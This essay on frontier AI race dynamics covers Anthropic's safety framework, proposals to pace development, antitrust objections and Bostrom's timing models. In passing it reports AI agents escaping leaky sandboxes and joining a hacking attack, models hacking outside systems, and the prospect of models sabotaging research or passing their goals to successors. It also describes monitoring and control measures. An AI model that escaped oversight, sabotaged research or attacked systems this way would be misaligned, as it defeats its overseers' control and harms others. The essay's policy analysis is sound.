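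The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed. Some rivals also introduced automated filters to block help with biological weapons, similar to those Anthropic had built.

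Lawmakers then drew on the frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all require frontier developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A company's voluntary policy rarely influences regulation this widely in under three years.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the spread of safety frameworks. METR was urging companies to adopt them in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish them. By then Anthropic had shown that a leading developer could operate under one, which probably made the promise easier to make.

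The measures that spread were also fairly easy to adopt. A company can publish a framework and filter dangerous biology questions without falling behind. Protecting a model from theft by a powerful state is far harder, and Anthropic now recommends that level of security for the whole industry instead of promising it alone. Market pressure seems to work well for spreading easy safeguards, but the argument for staying at the frontier matters most for safeguards that are hard to adopt.

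Rivals can copy a weaker safety commitment as easily as a stronger one. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a footnote that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Whether or not OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, both companies' caution now depended partly on how cautious their competitors were.

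Williams and Freund fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use the removal of Anthropic's pause pledge as an excuse to weaken them. They are more positive about Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model to do so.

So far, the worst version of their fear has not come true at OpenAI. Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI applied its own if-then commitment to Astra and delayed its largest training run. OpenAI kept to a demanding safeguard despite Anthropic's example.

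### Influence over governments

Anthropic originally hoped that its danger thresholds would discipline the company, and that evidence of a model crossing one would help persuade other developers and governments to act. In February, it concluded that the effort to persuade others had mostly failed. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

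Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking forced the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Company leaders soon offered plans. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* describes Amodei's proposal for a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body overseen by the government, starting with voluntary reviews, a plan that even Musk called "a good starting point". Altman proposed an international forum like the one for atomic energy.

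Officials plainly listen to people who run frontier companies. It is less clear that they need to hear from a careful company at the very front, since GPT-5.6 also influenced the government and Hassabis's plan won praise from all sides. Influence also doesn't always lead to stricter rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei took a better position in his November essay, that any federal law should mainly be a floor that states can exceed.

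Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the whole arrangement. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and was preparing to go public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic's commercial success gives it both a hearing and a large stake in what it asks for. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf does not think people should entrust him with so much power.

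Williams and Freund argue that if no company can act alone, as Anthropic says, then Anthropic should be pushing hard for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026 they thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. Amodei's legislative proposals since then partly answer this criticism. The proposals also make it easier to check whether Anthropic is using its position as it says it will, because one can compare what its lobbyists support with what its chief executive has written.

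### When Anthropic would stop

Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is an important concession, because it means that the behaviour of rivals would not always justify continuing. But it is hard to say what evidence would meet the condition. The failure of a safety technique shows only that the technique doesn't work, and someone who believes AI can be built safely can always hope that the next one will work.

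Two warnings in the past year were not enough to make Anthropic stop scaling. The Hugging Face attack led Amodei to call for a slower pace rather than a halt, and the company continued after Hubinger admitted that it has no plan that solves the problem.

A finding of high risk would not automatically require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, but it can then proceed on grounds of marginal risk if it explains how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the decision. These checks are worthwhile, but they don't set a point at which the company must stop.

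Favaro and Clark warn that as models build their successors, today's rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and harder to understand, until people lose control. If Anthropic saw misalignment worsen over several generations of Claude, and each attempted remedy failed, it would have a strong reason to doubt that it could build the next one safely. Favaro and Clark also warn that people may be unable to build the tools to tell whether misalignment is getting better or worse.

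Anthropic's argument for staying implies an earlier stopping point than the one Amodei names. It justifies staying at the frontier only while Anthropic's care makes catastrophe less likely than it would be if other developers took its place. Anthropic could lose that advantage while safe AI was still possible in principle, for example if its safety methods stopped working on its newest models and it had nothing to replace them with. Embedded evaluators might detect this, but under the current policy the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether its risk assessments are adequate.

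## The case for slowing down together

Anthropic argues for staying at the frontier on the assumption that its rivals will keep scaling. If the same limits applied to everyone, a careful company could slow down without giving the lead to a careless one. Many people in the industry therefore believe that developers should slow down, but only if they do it together. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the chance of extinction rises by ten percentage points if country A stops alone but falls by forty if both countries stop.

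### From the employees' letter to the White House

In July 2026 employees of the leading developers put this view to the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities could soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

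As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories want to prepare the means of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down now. The number of signatures is good evidence that insiders want the option, but much weaker evidence that they would use it today. Some also attached conditions. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI wrote that the plan works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

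In September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer lets evaluators such as METR check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

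Amodei means pacing development, not halting it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety advocate Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 mph.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. The other steps depend on it, since no company will slow down because of a rival's promise that it can't check. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish the banks. He is right that voluntary evaluators are much weaker. METR can report that a company has broken its word, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run.

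The leaders of rival companies responded quickly. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors agree on their pace, Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The evidence that Hassabis agreed is thinner. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) lists him among those who agreed, but it is a blog post that treats the whole campaign as marketing.

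On 29 September Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems.
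- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. This achieves part of Amodei's first two steps, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company can make its models more capable. The Accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the companies had already put several of the measures into practice.

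*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. On the same day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee with its own auditors might have heard those warnings, but to act on them it would have had to overrule the executives. Many voters would probably like stronger measures. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly.

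### How a law could slow developers down

In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Developers could not use a significantly more capable model to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait considerably. The fifth principle is pacing. Lifland reports that Amodei sees more promise in blocking models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards than in capping the computing power used for AI research.

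Amodei would let the government block internal training as well as public release, so the law would cover models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. He also opposes letting companies use compliance with the law as a defense against lawsuits, a position Mowshowitz approves of.

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published about a week after the July letter, goes into more detail. It describes four options the US government could impose on its own developers, starting with the simplest.

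The first is a temporary halt. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The companies would still earn money, and the government would need almost no preparation. But companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could find ways to run models more efficiently. The project sees the halt as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

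Under the second option, companies would have to devote perhaps 70% of their computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. A regulator would find the safety share hard to enforce, because most research improves both safety and capabilities. The project would address this by making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used that computing power to improve capabilities would then be funding improvements that its competitors could use.

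Companies may keep their best methods out of published research because rivals will read it, and the safety work may then be less relevant to their real models. The project would therefore start with a safety share of around 5% and raise it if the results were good. Companies would also have to stop training on customer data and stop buying AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise a customer could use the 70% to produce training material and send it back.

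The third option allows only older models to do AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but a large effect when progress is fast and the old model is far behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. Amodei's waiting period works the same way but is much shorter. Lifland considers it helpful but wants it extended.

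The last option is to require each company to keep its assessed risk below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk of letting the company continue. This would reward companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. A developer that withdrew a misaligned model, or chose a less efficient design that people could understand better, could earn permission to continue. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

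In the summer the project thought a well-run risk cap would be the ideal system. By December it was arguing that a risk cap was wrong for the present, and preferred caps on research computing power. That change is sensible because auditors can measure computing power much more reliably than they can measure what a model can do. Experts still disagree about the abilities of today's models, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's July models.

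### How far the United States can slow down alone

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks from AI "very small". The November essay contains little about other countries, so Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland disagrees because he expects that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably needs a deal.

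The main dispute is therefore over how much time safety research needs. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that, in the same essay, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. In the summer, the AI Futures Project put that lead at roughly four to eight months and thought China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. On that estimate, a domestic slowdown would provide about a year, the least Amodei asks for, and only by using up the whole lead. He therefore also needs a longer lead or a deal with China, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking a deal.

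Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to do first. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Lifland would halt first and then negotiate. The AI Futures Project now considers slowing down more urgent than it did in the summer, when its members all wanted to start with moderate limits but disagreed about whether to slow down sharply at once or wait until AI could fully automate software engineering.

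In reply to the obvious objection that both plans would benefit China, the project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and use American methods. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by a powerful state. If they race to build superhuman AI before fixing this, China could steal it almost immediately. A slowdown might lengthen the American lead if companies used it to improve security.

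In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They think a race could make war more likely and cause people to lose control of AI, whoever was ahead. Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China, but complains that people who fear a Chinese lead rarely explain which abilities they mean or how long the lead would have to last. He also cites a warning that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought its chance to do so was disappearing.

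These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. China's leaders could change their minds about superintelligence, perhaps because they watched American companies build it. The project's fallback is for American developers to speed up again if Chinese dominance seems imminent. That plan requires a government that can measure the gap accurately and companies that can restart quickly, and it won't work if China makes a sudden breakthrough in secret.

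### Two precedents for shared restraint

People who want a deal with China often point to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors into military bases and factories. They did this while each had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other, so deep mistrust does not rule out inspection.

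Missiles are easier to inspect than AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count, and a developer can copy a finished model like any other file. The large data centres that train frontier models are much easier to find. A more serious difficulty is that the treaty banned a whole class of missile, while pacing would allow a company to use a chip for some purposes and not others. American inspectors dealt with a small version of this problem at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, which assembled a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. They lived beside the plant and could X-ray the containers leaving it.

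The equivalent for AI would be equipment that shows whether a data centre is serving customers or training a new model. The AI Futures Project suggests monitoring network traffic, or modifying chips so that they can only run existing models. These tools need more development before rival states could rely on them. Inspectors would also need to find chips that a country had kept outside the agreement.

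The missile treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. An AI agreement could end more dangerously. During a long slowdown, countries might accumulate huge numbers of chips not used for AI development. If the agreement collapsed, they could use them all at once and advance very suddenly. The project has proposed what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter this.

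The other precedent people often cite is a voluntary pause in genetic engineering. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumours. Scientists appear to have respected the request. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, which it relaxed as the evidence became more reassuring.

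This precedent fits Amodei's proposals quite well in one respect. Researchers postponed only some experiments, before anyone was hurt, and used the time to decide on conditions for restarting them, so the moratorium was closer to pacing the field than to ending it. But public funders had great influence over these scientists, who were competing mainly for discoveries and reputation. Little commercial money was at stake, and nobody expected a laboratory that broke the moratorium to gain power over other countries. The scientists were also free to agree among themselves, which competing companies often are not.

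### Antitrust law and protection for incumbents

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competing AI companies agreed to delay better models, a court might see this as an ordinary agreement to restrict output. Good intentions would not justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society argued could endanger the public by encouraging cheap work. The Court held that people who think competition itself is dangerous should take their case to Congress.

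About a week after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan reports that the complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark that companies would need a waiver to coordinate on pace and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit alleges harm to paying subscribers. Similar statements do not prove an agreement, since each company is free to slow down on its own. But the suit gives executives a reason to say less about their plans, both to each other and to the public.

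AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration calls the request "moat-digging" because it suspects the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubts the sincerity of companies that request both safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

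There is good reason to oppose a broad antitrust exemption, which could allow the largest companies to protect their profits in the name of safety. But companies may not need one, because existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, as the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. And if Congress imposed the same speed limit on every developer, the companies could obey it without making any agreement with each other. Antitrust law is therefore a weak objection to the laws that Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose, though it is a strong objection to a private pact.

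Even a law could protect incumbents. Trent says the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but shields leading companies from competition. Auditors and board committees cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and during a slowdown a leading company could spend less on research while still selling its existing models. A law that slowed only the development of the most capable models would instead give smaller companies time to catch up.

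The companies' finances add to the suspicion. Karpf observes that Amodei has not delayed Anthropic's stock market listing despite his worries. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Limits on research computing power would be a better test of sincerity than either decision, since they would remove one of the leading companies' main advantages. Amodei has been less enthusiastic about these limits than about blocking individual models.

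## The case for carrying on at full speed

Some in the industry do not want to slow down, whether alone or together. When Amodei repeated his call for a slower pace at a San Francisco conference on 15 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued against it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) carries the Guardian's report of his advice: "Run as fast as you can." Two weeks later Huang signed the White House Accord, which did not require him to change his position because none of its safeguards limits speed.

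Some people reach Huang's conclusion because they doubt that the danger is real. Others accept that it may be, but think a slowdown would cause too many deaths, help China, or protect the leading companies from competition.

### Doubts about the danger

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known sceptic. Formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, he now runs AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different kind of AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that today's AI is not clever enough to control people, and that no superhuman system will appear suddenly because AI improves gradually across many fields. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*,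 reports that he also said developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames the summer's incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test models. He is right that sandboxes leaked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaks explain how agents got out, but not why about 700 of them joined an attack once they could. They are also a poor reason for carrying on, since the same companies are training the next models.

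Some of LeCun's claims about what AI can't do have held up better than others. In January he said that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls them "completely useless" with signals from the physical world, such as video from industrial sensors, and points to the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars. This year's warnings don't contradict his claims about the physical world. But a model doesn't need a body for hacking or AI research, which are done in software. In Seoul, LeCun said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. That exception covers most of the abilities that worry people who want to slow down.

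The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are milder sceptics. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that people can control and that will change society over decades. Slow adoption would give most of the economy time to adapt, but it is less reassuring about AI developers, who already use their newest models in their own work.

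The sceptics' strongest argument is that nobody has shown AI could kill everyone, and the July attack came nowhere near doing so. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but not to have no concerns at all, because there is also no evidence that more capable models will be safe.

### What delay costs in lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a serious subject, still sees the danger but thinks long delays are usually a mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, not like playing Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease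 and reverse ageing.

He counts only the interests of people alive today, who on average have about 40 years left. He supposes that success would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%. People could then expect to live about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400, more years. If p is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now beats never launching it when:

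- (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p is below 97%.

The huge reward explains this startling figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would drop to 33%.

Bostrom describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long it should do so depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Society should tolerate far more risk if the AI also reduces death rates, so longer lives do more than higher incomes to justify the risk.

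### The best time to launch

In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers it by 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people die in that year. Each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which amounts to a loss of about 2 percentage points across the whole population. At this level of risk, waiting and launching are almost equally good.

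More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and g the proportion of the risk that safety work removes each year, with r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that one should launch once the risk has fallen to:

- (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The table gives this threshold for several rates of safety progress, along with the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

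| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

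Higher risk favours a longer wait, or at least never a shorter one. The longest waits make sense when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that people alive today do better to gamble, even at a 50% risk of extinction.

In Bostrom's model, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a warning that raises the estimated risk from 5% to 50% changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting more than nine years. The model therefore supports full speed only for someone who thinks the risk is low or safety research is nearly useless.

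Some results are more robust than others. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours an immediate launch, but if people care 3% less about each later year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. By contrast, with a 20% risk that halves every year, the best wait stays between 1.9 and 2.6 years under all these assumptions.

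The best wait also depends on the size of the reward. In Bostrom's formula, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait is eight months if superintelligence would give people 1,360 extra years of life, but nearly eleven years if it would give them 20.

### Whose lives, and whose decision

Anyone who cares about future generations will want to wait even longer, because extinction would keep all of them from being born, while a delay of a few decades would do them little harm. Bostrom showed in 2003 that when future generations count, very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. He leaves that perspective out of the new paper and says it does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström nevertheless calls the paper accelerationist, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

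The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since the public has not agreed to an AI launch the way a heart patient agrees to an operation. Bostrom accepts that the old and the ill have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and the healthy, so no single date would suit everyone.

His argument also applies awkwardly to a single developer. About seven million people will die during the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed its next training run. Those deaths count against the delay only if superintelligence arrives six weeks later because of it, which is unlikely if rivals keep going. A developer therefore can't make full use of two popular defences at once, namely that delay leads to many deaths and that others would build the technology anyway.

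Bostrom advises developers to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the real system. In the eight scenarios he works through with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause after reaching that capability lasts between zero and 1.3 years. Speeding up beforehand can even be worthwhile. If the technology would otherwise take ten years and safety work would remove only 5% of the risk each year until then, he would ideally get there at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

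This advice assumes that a system is fairly safe while researchers are studying it before launch. In Bostrom's model, AI causes its catastrophe at launch, but the July attack began inside OpenAI, during testing. If a system can do serious harm at that stage, developers have to take some of the precautions before they build it.

### If China does not wait

Critics can oppose a slowdown because they fear China without disputing the danger of AI. In response to the employees' letter, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that submitting to a global body that sets the pace would leave America more vulnerable without restraining China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that others asked why Chinese developers would wait for American ones. The Chinese government lent their doubts some support when it accused the United States of "AI hegemonism"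 the day before the letter appeared.

This is a serious objection to a long halt by the United States alone, because the American lead is short. It is much weaker against a pause of a few weeks, and it doesn't really apply to the letter, which asked for an international effort. By their own reasoning, these critics would have to reconsider if China stopped too and inspectors could confirm it. Bostrom suggests a limited version of this arrangement, in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

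### Who gains from a slowdown

People with very different politics suspect the companies' motives. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites both Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Doctorow is a novelist and left-wing campaigner against corporate monopolies, while Horowitz is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups and campaigns for light regulation.

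A slowdown could protect incumbents in several ways. Compulsory audits burden small companies most, a freeze on new models would keep today's leaders in front, and restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, would remove the leaders' cheapest competitors. In *Ben Horowitz*, a July podcast, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed what would happen if a few developers came to dominate AI, and Horowitz defended open models as critical for security and competition.

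Horowitz has money at stake, but Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, makes a similar complaint against his own interest. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports his warning that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly with great power over public policy. *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarises an interview in which the Trump adviser David Sacks said that making a product safe is a company's basic duty and no reason to ask for relief from antitrust or liability law.

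*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter, led by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, which argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe because attackers can breach them and users can misuse them. The July attack gave defenders of open models some evidence for this, since a closed American model did most of the damage and an open Chinese one, GLM 5.2, helped Hugging Face defend itself.

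But the evidence that Anthropic wants to ban such competitors is weak. Amodei wrote in July that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A high capability threshold for testing would mostly burden the leading companies. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the trailing company keeps racing until it catches up.

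The capture objection is a strong reason to distrust rules that the leading companies write for themselves, but it doesn't justify a developer ignoring a warning about its own models. The AI Daily Brief found that the most common complaint about the employees' letter was that the signatories wanted the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Someone who holds this view can, without contradiction, oppose a law and want the company to stop.

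### Evidence that should stop a sceptic

LeCun attributes the summer's incidents to leaky sandboxes, so he should change his mind if an agent escapes from a well-built one with every safeguard switched on. A sudden jump in ability would also contradict his belief in gradual progress, but by then it might be too late to stop. His comparison with jets suggests a more useful test. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft after a failure that engineers don't understand, without waiting for proof that the next flight will crash. By that standard, a developer should stop when its agents do something dangerous that it can't explain.

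Bostrom also works out how a developer should respond to tests. In this version of his model, the true risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. The developer tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing each test equals the risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

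Even these crude tests are worth having. In one scenario, the technology is five years away and safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year until then. Under the best policy, the average wait is less than five months if the initial risk was 1%, and 5.6 years if it was 99%. Compared with choosing a date in advance, testing increases the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, good test results shorten the wait.

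Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. OpenAI let the results of its Astra tests change its plans in August. A developer that would carry on whatever the tests showed would get no benefit from testing, however low it believed the risk to be.

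## Whether one developer's restraint slows the field

OpenAI's two-week pause in August was too short to show what rivals would do if a leading developer stopped for months. No frontier developer has stopped for that long, so most of the evidence comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

One developer's restraint could slow the others if they decide to slow down too, or if they had been learning from the leader and no longer can. It could also reduce the danger without slowing the others, if the developer's own AI accounted for much of it. Economists and philosophers have built race models that each include only some of these effects, which explains much of their disagreement.

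### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The teams differ in skill, and each decides once how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, so a reckless team can beat a more skilful one. The less careful the winner was, the greater the chance of disaster. The danger can increase with the number of teams and with enmity, meaning how badly each team wants the others not to win.

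Surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that information about rivals also makes the race more dangerous. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut its precautions that it would lack if it knew nothing about its rivals.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) even though they expect it to leave them worse off.

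Both results suggest that a race with fewer competitors is safer, so a developer that dropped out might help if nobody took its place. But firms in these models decide once and cannot respond to each other, so the models can't show whether a rival would also slow down if one developer did.

### Two firms that can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change. A catastrophe cannot occur while the more capable firm stays within what safety can handle. Beyond that point, the firms face a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms care only about profits, so any concern for other people's lives would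 make restraint easier than the model suggests.

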